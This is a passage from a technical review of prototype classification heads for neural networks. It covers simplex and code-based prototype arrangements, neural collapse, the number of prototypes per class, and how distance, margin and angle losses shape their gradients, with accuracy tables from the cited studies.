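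$$0 \le \Big\lVert \sum_i m_i \Big\rVert^2 = K + \sum_{i \neq j} m_i \cdot m_j .$$

The last sum has K(K − 1) terms, so their average, and therefore the largest term, is at least −1/(K − 1). An arrangement whose largest cosine equals this bound must have all its cosines equal. This is the simplex arrangement, which for three classes is the equilateral triangle used earlier.

One-hot vectors are the natural comparison. Each has a 1 in its class's position and 0 everywhere else, so any two are exactly 90° apart.

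| Classes K | Angle in the simplex arrangement | Extra distance over one-hot vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 22% |
| 10 | 96.4° | 5.4% |
| 100 | 90.6° | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.06° | 0.05% |

With many classes there is almost nothing to gain, because a large set of vectors can't all point away from each other. In *A Coding-Theoretic Analysis of Hyperspherical Prototypical Learning Geometry*, Lindström, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024) draw the same conclusion from a classical bound on points on a sphere.

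Even at K = 10, the simplex arrangement's extra 6.4° matters only under cosine scoring, which measures angles from the origin. Subtracting the average of the K one-hot vectors from each of them and then rescaling produces exactly the simplex arrangement, so the two differ only in size and in where the origin lies. A head that uses Euclidean distance is unaffected by the position of the origin as long as the backbone can shift its features, and γ can compensate for the difference in size.

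### Building the arrangement

The simplex arrangement fits whenever D is at least K − 1, and it can be built in several equivalent ways. Pang and colleagues' Max-Mahalanobis centres are a scaled version, with one setting that controls how far apart they are. Such centres can be built one coordinate at a time. With three classes, the first centre goes at (1, 0). The second needs a cosine of −1/2 with the first, so its first coordinate is −1/2, and a second coordinate of √3/2 gives it unit length. The third needs a cosine of −1/2 with both, which leaves only (−1/2, −√3/2).

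Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix*, add one class at a time instead. Their matrix $P_k$ has the prototypes for k + 1 classes as its columns:

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1}^{\top} \\ \mathbf{0} & \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{k^2}}\; P_{k-1} \end{pmatrix} .$$

When a class is added to k existing ones, its prototype goes at 1 on a new axis. The old prototypes are scaled by √(1 − 1/k²) and moved to −1/k on that axis, which keeps their length at one. The cosine between any two old prototypes changes from −1/(k − 1) to 1/k² − (1 − 1/k²)/(k − 1), which equals −1/k, the same as their cosine with the new prototype.

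Prototypes more than 90° apart usually can't be placed in the backbone's own feature space. A standard ResNet replaces negative values with zero just before it averages its features, and two vectors without negative entries are never more than 90° apart. A learned linear layer therefore has to come between the backbone and the prototypes. In Kasarla and colleagues' set-up with ten classes, the network outputs nine numbers, and a fixed matrix of prototypes turns them into ten logits.

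When they let training adjust the matrix, starting from the same values, accuracy got worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). Fixing the matrix doesn't restrict the classifier's predictions, because a learned linear layer followed by the matrix rules out only a constant added to all the logits, which softmax ignores. The difference in accuracy must again come from how training proceeds.

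### Fewer dimensions than classes

If D is smaller than K − 1, the simplex arrangement doesn't fit. In two dimensions the best arrangement spaces the prototypes evenly around a circle, which puts 100 classes 3.6° apart. In three dimensions mathematicians know the best arrangement only for up to 14 points and for 24, so designers use approximations for other numbers of classes.

Mettes and colleagues improve an initial set of points by gradient descent. Moving only the closest pair at each step would be slow, so they minimize the average, over all prototypes, of each one's largest cosine with any other. After each step they scale the points back to length one. Lindström and colleagues replace this average with a smooth approximation to the single largest cosine, which they sharpen during optimization. Their version reaches the −1/(K − 1) bound when there are enough dimensions, while Mettes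 and colleagues' falls short. Either computation takes seconds on a laptop, even for 1,000 classes.

Lindström and colleagues also build prototypes from error-correcting codes, which are sets of bit strings that differ from one another in many places. They replace each 0 with −1/√D and each 1 with +1/√D, where D is the string length, so two strings that differ in d places become unit vectors with cosine 1 − 2d/D. For example, any two of the strings 000, 011, 101 and 110 differ in two places, so their vectors have cosine −1/3, the best possible separation for four classes.

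Reed–Muller codes, a standard family, keep all prototypes at least 90° apart once D reaches half of K, with K first rounded up to a power of two. This takes 64 dimensions for 100 classes and 512 for 1,000. No arrangement can do this in fewer than K/2 dimensions, because a D-dimensional space holds at most 2D directions that are all at least 90° apart. For any even K, a simpler way to get the same geometry is to place one class at each end of K/2 perpendicular axes.

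Mettes and colleagues tested their prototypes on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-32, comparing them with other prototypes under the same loss and training settings. The table shows accuracy in percent. The word-vector prototypes come from a language model's representation of each class name.

| Dimensions | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread by gradient descent | 51.1 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
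| Word vectors | 29.0 | 44.5 | 54.3 | 57.6 |
| One-hot | – | – | – | 62.1 |

Cutting the dimensions from 100 to 25 lowered accuracy by two points, but accuracy was still higher than with one-hot vectors in 100 dimensions. Cutting to 10 lowered it by another twelve points. At 200 dimensions accuracy was 63.7%, so the extra dimensions didn't help.

Mettes and colleagues' measurements don't support better separation as the reason their prototypes outperform one-hot vectors. In 100 dimensions, their closest pair of prototypes has a cosine of 0.05, slightly worse than the 0 between any two one-hot vectors. They point instead to the mean and maximum separation. But their mean is the same as that of the word vectors, which did much worse, so it can't explain the lead. The maximum shows only that some pairs lie well beyond 90°.

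Lindström and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34 and a cross-entropy loss on the cosines. Accuracy levelled off once there were about as many dimensions as classes. The 99-dimensional prototypes of Kasarla and colleagues gave the highest accuracy, and one family of 63-dimensional codes was nearly as accurate as one-hot vectors. Across all the trained models, better-separated prototypes tended to give higher accuracy, but models with the same largest cosine between two prototypes differed a lot in accuracy.

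### Which class gets which point

Some of that variation comes from how classes are assigned to points. The assignment does not matter in a simplex arrangement, because all pairs of points are equally far apart. With fewer dimensions than a simplex needs, some pairs are closer than others, so it matters which classes are placed close together.

Reed–Muller codes separate K classes as well as K/2 dimensions allow, but in Lindström and colleagues' tests they were less accurate than that separation would suggest. The codes put K/2 pairs of classes, or 50 pairs for 100 classes, at exactly opposite points, and these pairs included leopard and lion, shrew and skunk, and seal and shark. This plausibly lowers accuracy because an image that looks partly like a leopard and partly like a lion ends up near the centre of the sphere, where it is about equally close to every class.

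Mettes and colleagues use the class names to help place the prototypes. They add a loss term that makes the similarity ranking of the prototypes follow that of the names' word vectors. On CIFAR-100 with five-dimensional prototypes, this raised accuracy from 28.7% to 37.0%.

*Hyperspherical Classification with Dynamic Label-to-Prototype Assignment* (Saadabadi, Dabouei and colleagues, 2024) keeps the points fixed and uses the training data to choose which class is assigned to each one. The method keeps a running average of each class's features. Once per epoch, it uses the Hungarian algorithm, an exact and fast procedure for such matching problems, to reassign the K classes to the K points so that the total similarity between averages and points is as large as possible. Training then pulls each image towards the point currently assigned to its class.

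On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-32, this gave 57.2% accuracy in 10 dimensions, 64.6% in 25 and 66.2% in 50. The gain over Mettes and colleagues' static assignment was six percentage points in 10 dimensions, where the prototypes are most crowded, and about one and a half in 25 and 50. In 100 dimensions, where the prototypes are nearly equidistant and there is little to gain from matching, accuracy fell to 62.9%, two percentage points below the static version.

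That drop again suggests that separation isn't the main influence on accuracy. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Saadabadi and colleagues list 37.2% for a fixed simplex arrangement and 44.7% for Mettes and colleagues' imperfectly separated points. The training losses differ, and probably matter more here than the geometry. (Their softmax baseline needs care. Its figures of 62.1% on CIFAR-100 and 33.1% on ImageNet-200 are the ones Mettes and colleagues report for one-hot prototypes.)

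### Softmax networks find the simplex themselves

An ordinary softmax head often ends up close to the simplex arrangement through training alone. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven image datasets, and kept training them long after they classified nearly all the training images correctly. Four changes occurred together, which they named neural collapse.

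The features of each class shrank towards their class mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means became equally long and the cosines between them approached −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes, so they formed a simplex arrangement. The head's weight vectors lined up with the class means, and the network's decisions on test images increasingly agreed with the nearest class mean.

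Papyan and colleagues proved that the last two follow from the first two if the linear layer minimizes squared error on the features or maximizes the margin between classes. Once the class means form a simplex arrangement, the best weight vectors are proportional to them. The means also have equal length, so dot products and distances rank the classes in the same order.

It is harder to explain why the class means should form a simplex. Roughly, cross-entropy pushes the classes apart while a penalty on large weights and features limits the lengths of these vectors, and the simplex gives the most separation for a given length. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) lists several derivations from explicit optimization models, including some for unequal class sizes. Many of these models treat the feature vectors as free variables, which, as *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*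 (2026) notes, leaves out the limits the backbone's architecture imposes.

When the classes are balanced, fixing the prototypes at the vertices of a simplex loses little accuracy, because softmax training tends toward the same arrangement. It should also gain little. Kasarla and colleagues improved their networks by less than one point on balanced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by adding a fixed matrix.

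When classes have unequal numbers of training images, frequent classes influence the weights more than rare ones, and the learned weights of rare classes can crowd together. On the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the same fixed matrix raised a ResNet-32's accuracy from 57.0% to 69.7%. *Space Alignment Matters* (2025) instead presents ways to realign class means with classifier weights on such data.

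Fixed prototypes also suit a classifier that must learn new classes in stages, since the old prototypes don't move when new ones come into use. *Divide-and-Conquer for Enhancing Unlabeled Learning, Stability, and Plasticity in Semi-supervised Continual Learning* (2025) describes one such method, which aligns each class's features to a preset simplex.

The simplex may not be an ideal arrangement. Continuing to train towards collapse raised test accuracy by a median of only 0.35 percentage points across Papyan and colleagues' 21 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for their ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for their DenseNet. They also chose each network's learning rate to give the best test result in the last epoch, which favours long training.

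Collapse on training images doesn't carry over to test images either. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and reports several settings where more collapse on the training set went with worse test performance, including on new tasks. Training features lie very close to their prototypes, so a raw-distance threshold set on them would reject many ordinary test images.

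The simplex isn't always the best arrangement, even in theory. *CÆNL* (2026) cites results for deeper models in which solutions that use fewer directions do better than the simplex. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes networks trained on modular arithmetic in which the geometry of the task governs the features. Image classes can also be related, but a simplex ignores this and places leopards as far from lions as from lorries.

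Anyone with a trained softmax network can check how close it is before building a new head. The most direct test is to compute the class means and count how often the nearest mean and the softmax head disagree on test images. *CÆNL* points out that measuring only how tightly the classes cluster isn't enough, because that doesn't measure the angles or the weights.

### How many prototypes per class

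If the backbone can shrink a whole class to a point, as in neural collapse, the class does not need a second prototype. Yang and colleagues explain their results similarly.

Three groups varied the number of prototypes, and the table shows their clean accuracy in percent. The first column is Yang and colleagues' distance softmax, the next two are Fostiropoulos and Itti's head, and the last is Wang and colleagues' class averages with a ResNet-101.

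| Prototypes per class | CIFAR-10, distance softmax | CIFAR-10, contrastive loss | SVHN, contrastive loss | ImageNet, class averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.70 | 88.98 | 94.87 | 77.31 |
| 2 | 90.40 | 88.12 | 94.61 | 77.54 |
| 3 | 90.37 | – | – | 77.68 |
| 4 | 90.67 | – | – | 77.80 |
| 5 | 90.46 | 85.81 | 94.43 | – |
| 10 | – | 83.80 | 94.07 | – |

Yang and colleagues' results show no trend with the number of prototypes per class. The largest gap is 0.33 points, about what one would expect from repeating the same run. The test may also be less informative than it looks, because they don't state the prototypes' starting values. If they started them at zero, as in their other CIFAR-10 experiments, the prototypes of each class would have stayed identical throughout training, and the head would have behaved as if it had one per class.

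Fostiropoulos and Itti started their prototypes at random points, so the prototypes could separate, and accuracy fell at every step. They suspect that having many prototypes makes the optimization harder. Their loss may also contribute, since each image affects only the nearest prototype of each class. A prototype that starts far from its own class's features may rarely be the nearest, so the loss may do little to pull it towards them.

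Wang and colleagues avoid that problem by giving every cluster an equal share of images. They are the only group to see a gain, which was half a point when they went from one sub-centroid to four. They stopped at four because their hardware ran out of memory. ImageNet classes are also more varied than those of CIFAR-10, so extra prototypes have more variation to represent.

One prototype per class is the sensible default, and there is no evidence for using more on a dataset like CIFAR-10. On large and varied datasets, about four per class may be worth trying, provided they come from clustering the features rather than from random starts.

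## Choosing the training loss

A distance softmax and an ordinary softmax head can represent essentially the same classifiers, so the important factor is how training moves the features and prototypes, which depends mainly on the loss. Two losses can have the same target prototype for an image and still pull its features with very different strength.

### The training loop

*A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning* (Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati, 2025) describes a training loop that, with small changes, works for every loss below.

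1. Choose starting values for the backbone weights and the K prototypes.
2. Draw a batch of labelled images and run the backbone to get a feature vector h for each.
3. Compute the distance or cosine between each h and the prototypes, and average the loss over the batch.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each h and each prototype, and pass the gradient for h back through the backbone.
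5. Move the weights and prototypes a small step against their gradients, and return to step 2. Fixed prototypes stay where they are.

They also rescale every prototype to length 40 at the start of each epoch. On the CIFAR datasets they train for 200 epochs with batches of 64 images. The step sizes for the backbone and the prototypes both start at 0.1 and fall tenfold after a quarter, half and three quarters of training.

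The loss affects this loop only through its gradients. The gradient with respect to h matters most for the features, because training pushes h in the opposite direction with a strength equal to the gradient's size.

### Distance-based cross-entropy

Yang and colleagues call the cross-entropy of the distance softmax the distance-based cross-entropy (DCE). With one prototype per class, the loss and its gradient are

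$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma \lVert h - m_y \rVert^2 + \log \sum_{k} e^{-\gamma \lVert h - m_k \rVert^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = 2\gamma \Big( \sum_k p_k m_k - m_y \Big).$$

The gradient with respect to h is 2γ times the difference between the probability-weighted average of all the prototypes and the correct prototype, so it depends on h only through the probabilities.

With the same three prototypes A = (2, 0), B = (−1, √3) and C = (−1, −√3), and γ = 1, an image of class A at h = (1, 0) already has probability 0.995 for class A. The weighted average of the prototypes is therefore (1.985, 0), very close to A, and the gradient has size only 0.03. The loss barely pulls the image toward its prototype, even though the image is still one unit away.

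The gradient is small when γ is either very small or large. At the same point, its size is 0.04 with γ = 0.01, 0.31 with γ = 0.1, 0.03 with γ = 1 and about 10⁻²⁴ with γ = 10. A very small γ shrinks the gradient directly, while a large γ shrinks it by pushing A's probability close to 1 as soon as h is slightly closer to A than to the other prototypes. The best γ depends on how far apart the prototypes are, so a value from one paper may not suit a head with a different D or prototype length.

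### The N-prototype loss is the same loss

Fostiropoulos and Itti train their head with what they call the N-prototype loss. Let $s_i$ be the similarity between h and the nearest prototype of class i, which for Euclidean matching has to be the negative squared distance. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log \Big[ 1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,s_i - s_y} \Big].$$

They write the DCE probability of the correct class as $e^{\gamma s_y} / \sum_i e^{\gamma s_i}$. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{\gamma s_y}$ and taking the negative logarithm gives

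$$-\log p_y = \log \Big[ 1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,\gamma (s_i - s_y)} \Big].$$

With γ = 1, DCE and the N-prototype loss are identical when each class has one prototype. They differ only when classes have several, because DCE adds up the probabilities of all of a class's prototypes and the N-prototype loss uses just the nearest. The sum over classes in DCE also pushes h away from many rival prototypes at once, although Fostiropoulos and Itti say that their loss does this and DCE does not.

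They nevertheless report a large gap between the two. On CIFAR-10, their model reaches 89.0% clean accuracy and the DCE baseline 82.3%. Under the one-step attack, their model reaches 56.8% and the baseline 26.4%. Both losses add a pull towards the prototype, so the gap must come from other settings, such as γ, λ, D, the length of training or the choice of checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training). For every baseline they report the most robust of several checkpoints. That choice alone cut the clean accuracy of their plain ResNet from 92.2% to 82.8%.

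In their ablation runs, too, the two losses perform about as similarly as the algebra implies. The base model, which fell far short of the main results under attack, scores 27.4% under the one-step attack and 5.2% under the seven-step attack, compared with 26.4% and 6.4% for the DCE baseline. On SVHN, it scores 52.5% and 8.5%, compared with 51.0% and 5.6%.

The ablation also varied the similarity function, separately for training and testing. The table gives clean accuracy in percent. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

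| Training | Testing | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Euclidean | 88.98 | 94.87 |
| Euclidean | L1 | 88.98 | 94.87 |
| L1 | L1 | 86.34 | 94.63 |
| L1 | Euclidean | 83.60 | 94.42 |
| Cosine | Euclidean | 84.10 | 95.02 |
| Cosine | Cosine | 82.26 | 93.65 |

Training with Euclidean distance works clearly better than training with cosine similarity on CIFAR-10, while the choice hardly matters on SVHN. The cosine runs may have done worse because the N-prototype loss has no scaling factor γ, and the same may be true of Snell and colleagues' cosine runs. Without γ, even a perfect match gives the correct class a probability of only 0.25 when ten prototypes are arranged in a simplex.

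### Why softmax losses stop pulling features together

Pang and colleagues built their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss to avoid the fading pull. It is half the squared distance to a fixed centre, with no softmax:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert h - m_y \rVert^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = h - m_y .$$

The gradient's size is the distance to the centre. The table compares it with DCE at γ = 1 for images of class A. The last row adds a third coordinate, which is zero for every prototype.

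| Feature vector h | DCE gradient | MMC gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.03 | 1 |
| (2, 0), on the prototype | 0.00007, pushing outwards | 0 |
| (10, 0) | about 10⁻²⁵, pushing outwards | 8, pulling back |
| (1, 0, 5) | 0.03, none along the third axis | 5.1 |

Distance-based cross-entropy (DCE) pulls an image's features toward the correct class more strongly while the classes are still confused. The pull shrinks quickly once the features are on the correct side of the decision boundary. Because the gradient is a combination of differences between prototypes, DCE never pulls in directions perpendicular to all of those differences, which cancel in the softmax.

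Pang and colleagues express this in terms of density, the number of training features per unit of volume. Under the MMC loss, all features with loss ℓ lie on a sphere of radius √(2ℓ) around their centre. A low loss therefore guarantees a small volume, and the density near a feature grows like $\ell^{-(D-1)/2}$ as the loss falls. Under softmax, the features with a given loss lie roughly on a plane between the correct class and its closest rival. The plane is unbounded, so features with a low loss can still be far apart. The paper's density formula for softmax losses covers only heads in which each class has its own γ, and the ordinary case gets only the geometric argument. Pang and colleagues want dense regions because they expect a classifier to be more reliable where it has many training examples nearby.

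*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) plots a related effect on a toy problem with ten classes and 16 features. Prototypes trained with a distance softmax did not end up at the centres of their classes, but they came much closer when the loss scored each class separately against the rest. This is because moving all the prototypes together along an unused direction does not change the softmax probabilities, so nothing pulls the prototypes back to the features.

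Networks trained with softmax for long enough do gather their features around the class means, as the work on neural collapse found. Pang and colleagues are therefore too broad in blaming the softmax function. Even a weak pull toward the means can have a large effect over hundreds of epochs, especially with a penalty on large weights.

*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) attributes the less compact classes that cross-entropy produces to the freedom to change the lengths of features and weights. The paper compares ordinary cross-entropy with NormFace, an older loss that scales features and prototypes to length one and then applies softmax to their cosines. On CIFAR-10 training images, the mean squared distance between a feature vector and its class's weight vector was 0.59 with cross-entropy and 0.12 with NormFace. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.83 and 0.01.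 NormFace's lead is expected, since it directly optimises the angle behind this measure, but the result does show that a softmax loss can produce very compact classes. Fixing the length helps because a unit vector that points partly out of the plane of the prototypes has a shorter part inside it and so fits its own prototype less well, which means the loss now penalises features for using directions the prototypes don't.

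### Adding an explicit pull

Yang and colleagues keep the softmax and add a second term, the prototype loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DCE}} + \lambda \lVert h - m_y \rVert^2 ,$$

where $m_y$ is the nearest prototype of the correct class. The extra gradient is 2λ(h − m_y). At h = (1, 0) with λ = 0.1 it has size 0.2, about seven times the DCE gradient.

Even a small λ changes where features settle. With the prototypes held fixed and λ = 0.001, the outward push of DCE and the inward pull of the prototype loss balance about 0.03 beyond A. Without the prototype loss, there is no balance point. Features displaced in an unused direction also return to the prototype, but slowly, since at λ = 0.001 the pull at (1, 0, 5) is only 0.01. Yang and colleagues' plots of two-dimensional features for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are consistent with this. The clusters are elongated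 without the prototype loss and tighten steadily as λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

Adding a term weighted by λ to the DCE loss barely changes accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.28% with DCE alone and 99.33%, 99.29% and 99.30% with λ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Fostiropoulos and Itti add a similar term, which they call the prototype norm. Their ablation results are below, in percent.

| λ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, seven-step attack | SVHN, clean | SVHN, seven-step attack |
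|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.63 | 4.1 | 94.68 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 88.98 | 5.2 | 94.87 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 88.77 | 6.7 | 94.78 | 10.5 |

Clean accuracy changes by at most 0.35 points. Accuracy under attack rises with λ on both datasets, as expected from Pang and colleagues' argument, but stays very low.

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) still uses DCE plus λ times this pull as its representative of prototype learning. The combination is a reasonable starting point for anyone who plans to use the raw distance, since the pull term gives that distance a meaning. A designer who cares only about accuracy can leave the term out.

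The MMC loss drops the softmax from training altogether. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, it reached 92.7% clean accuracy, against 92.4% for a softmax loss with the same kind of fixed centres. Pang and colleagues chose the squared distance over the plain distance because the gradient of the plain distance is equally large for every image, however far the image is from its centre. Squaring gives outliers more influence, which speeds up training when the labels are reliable but would also make mislabelled images more harmful.

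### Margin losses

Yang and colleagues tried three other losses that compare only two squared distances, $d_y$ to the nearest correct prototype and $d_r$ to the nearest prototype of any other class. All three leave the other prototypes unchanged at each step, whereas DCE moves every prototype. Yang and colleagues say that DCE therefore converges faster than the two margin-based losses.

The minimum classification error (MCE) loss passes the difference through an S-shaped curve with steepness ξ:

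$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\xi (d_y - d_r)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = 2\xi\, \mathcal{L}(1 - \mathcal{L})(m_r - m_y).$$

The factor $\mathcal{L}(1 - \mathcal{L})$ is close to zero for images that are clearly classified correctly or clearly misclassified. If an image labelled A sits exactly on prototype B, the MCE gradient with ξ = 1 is about 0.00004, whereas the DCE gradient is 6.9. This protects training from wrong labels, but the head also stops learning from hard images early.

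The margin-based classification loss (MCL) is zero once the correct prototype is closer by a margin a:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; d_y - d_r + a), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = 2(m_r - m_y) \ \text{ if } \mathcal{L} > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

At h = (1, 0), the squared distance to the correct prototype minus the squared distance to the incorrect one is 1 − 7 = −6. A margin of 1 gives no gradient, and a margin of 10 gives a gradient of magnitude 6.9. If the network doubles all its features and prototypes, the difference becomes −24, which satisfies the margin of 10 even though the classifier's decisions stay the same. The margin therefore has to match the scale of the feature space, which the designer does not know in advance.

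The generalised version (GMCL) removes the scale by dividing by the sum of the distances:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{d_y - d_r}{d_y + d_r} + a\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = \frac{4\,[\,d_r (h - m_y) - d_y (h - m_r)\,]}{(d_y + d_r)^2} \ \text{ if } \mathcal{L} > 0 .$$

The ratio, which Sato and Yamada also used in Generalized LVQ, always lies between −1 and 1, so the margin a can be any number between 0 and 1. In the example the ratio equals −0.75. It reaches −1 only when h is on its prototype, so a margin close to 1 pulls features almost onto their prototypes.

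With the prototype loss added to each training loss, accuracy on the handwritten Chinese characters was 97.61% for MCL, 97.58% for DCE, 97.36% for GMCL and 97.35% for MCE. The gap between MCL and DCE is about 70 images out of 224,590, which is too small to justify tuning MCL's margin.

### Losses on angles

Mettes and colleagues use fixed prototypes of length one and penalise only the angle θ between h and its prototype:

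$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \cos\theta)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = 2(1 - \cos\theta)\Big( \frac{\cos\theta \; h}{\lVert h \rVert^2} - \frac{m_y}{\lVert h \rVert} \Big).$$

(Their printed loss takes the absolute value of the dot product, which would make a vector pointing the opposite way a perfect match. Their gradient does not, so this is probably a slip.)

The gradient of (1 − cos θ)² with respect to h is perpendicular to h and has size 2(1 − cos θ) sin θ / ‖h‖, or about θ³/‖h‖ for small θ in radians. At 10° from the prototype with ‖h‖ = 1, this is 0.005, compared with 0.17 for the plain loss 1 − cos θ. So even without a softmax, a loss can have a very small gradient near the prototype.

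Koromilas and colleagues modify NormFace instead. NormFace compares each image with the K prototypes. Their NTCE loss compares the prototype of the image's class with all M images in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\hat m_{y_i} \cdot \hat h_i / \tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\hat m_{y_i} \cdot \hat h_j / \tau}} ,$$

where hats mark unit vectors and τ is a temperature that does the work of 1/(2γ). The sum includes other images of the same class, which the loss therefore pushes away from their own prototype. Their NONL loss leaves those images out of the sum.

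NTCE and NONL are only slightly more accurate than NormFace. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.4% for NormFace, 72.9% for NTCE and 73.6% for NONL. On ImageNet, it was 76.4%, 76.7% and 76.5%, respectively. Both new losses need large batches, probably because a prototype gets a gradient only when its class appears in the batch, and a small batch leaves out most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

They also show that a prototype head can work without a prototype loss. They trained a backbone with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away, and then used the class means as prototypes. These prototypes matched a separately trained linear layer on three of four datasets and were two points better on the fourth, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

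### Newer losses that use distance

The inverse-distance formula of Baek and colleagues, called harmonic loss, has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = n \Big[ \frac{h - m_y}{d_y^2} - \sum_k p_k \frac{h - m_k}{d_k^2} \Big],$$

where $d_k$ is here the unsquared distance. At h = (1, 0) with n = 2 its size is 0.57, nineteen times that of DCE. Close to A the loss is about $d_y^2/6$, so it pulls like a weak squared distance. With larger n it is roughly proportional to $d_y^{\,n}$ there, and the pull fades faster.

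Miller-Golub and colleagues point out that scaling all the features and prototypes together leaves harmonic probabilities unchanged, so inflating them doesn't reduce the loss. In Baek and colleagues' toy runs, the weight norm levelled off under harmonic loss but kept growing under cross-entropy.

Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati's Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes (DPNP) combine attraction with repulsion. In its ordinary, non-adversarial form the loss for one image is

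$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{m_y \cdot h / \alpha}}{\sum_k e^{m_k \cdot h / \alpha}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{2} \lVert h - m_y \rVert^2 - \frac{\lambda_2}{2} R(h - m_r) - \frac{\lambda_3}{2K} \sum_j R(m_j - m_j') .$$

Here α = 40 is the length of the prototypes, $m_r$ is the wrong prototype nearest to h, and $m_j'$ is the other prototype nearest to $m_j$. R sums the square roots of the absolute values of its vector's coordinates. The λ₂ term pushes features away from $m_r$, and the λ₃ term pushes close prototypes apart. With 512 features, all three λ are 0.1.

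The square roots are meant to make the push strongest at short range. But the derivative of √|v| is ±1/(2√|v|) for each coordinate separately, so two prototypes that are far apart still get a very strong push along any coordinate where they have nearly equal values. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) trains a later version on adversarial images, dropping the λ₂ term and keeping the λ₃ term.

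Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati use the dot product because squared distance in the softmax had made learning "more sensitive and trickier" in their earlier work. But when all prototypes have length α, a softmax over m · h/α equals a distance softmax with γ = 1/(2α), which is 0.0125 here. The improvement probably came from the smaller γ and the fixed length, not from replacing distance with the dot product.

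Accuracy with a ResNet-18, in percent, shows which terms matter. DPP is the same loss without the two repulsion terms.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flower-102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.81 | 75.12 | 92.16 |
| Cross-entropy + separate learned centres | 93.87 | 75.20 | 93.12 |
| DPP | 95.16 | 78.56 | 94.64 |
| DPNP | 95.40 | 79.01 | 95.18 |

Most of the gain comes from using one set of vectors as both classifier weights and class centres. Repulsion between prototypes increased the smallest angle between them on CIFAR-100 from 69° to 84°, but added less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

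### What goes wrong and how it shows

The worst failure is the collapse to zero of learned prototypes that have only attraction to guide them. Halving all the features and prototypes cuts a squared-distance loss to a quarter, so the loss falls smoothly while accuracy stays near chance. Besides fixing the centres, Pang and colleagues propose, but did not test, an elastic version in which each prototype can move but pays a penalty for leaving its preset centre:

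$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert h - m_y \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\alpha} \lVert m_y - m_y^* \rVert^2 ,$$

where $m_y^*$ is the preset centre and α sets how loosely the penalty holds the prototype. The two losses coincide as α goes to zero.

A milder form of this problem can occur even with a softmax term in the loss. *One-shot Face Recognition by Promoting Underrepresented Classes* (2017) reports that overtraining with the centre loss produced feature vectors that were too short and gave worse results than training without it. Designers using a prototype loss should therefore track the distances between prototypes as well as the loss, and reduce λ if the distances keep shrinking.

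The scale of the distances may partly explain the slow start that Fostiropoulos and Itti saw with random prototypes. If the 64 coordinates of each prototype come from a standard normal distribution and h starts near zero, the squared distances average 64 and typically differ by ten or more between classes. With γ = 1, the head then gives nearly all the probability to one arbitrary class, whatever the image. Ten equal probabilities give a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so a much higher first recorded loss means that γ or the prototypes are too large.

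A loss that stays at ln K from the start suggests that γ is too small or that the prototypes coincide. If γ is too large, the training loss quickly drops to near zero while the features are still far from their prototypes, so the problem is visible only in the raw distances.

With MCL, a margin that is too small makes the loss zero for most images before accuracy has levelled off. If the loss is stuck at exactly the margin, *a*, the correct and rival prototypes are equally far from every image, usually because the features or the prototypes have collapsed to one point.

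## Comparing clean accuracy with a softmax baseline

A prototype head that trains well still has to be as accurate on ordinary test images as the softmax head it replaces. Most published gaps between the two are under one percentage point, and small differences in experimental procedure can produce gaps that large.

### What a fair comparison needs

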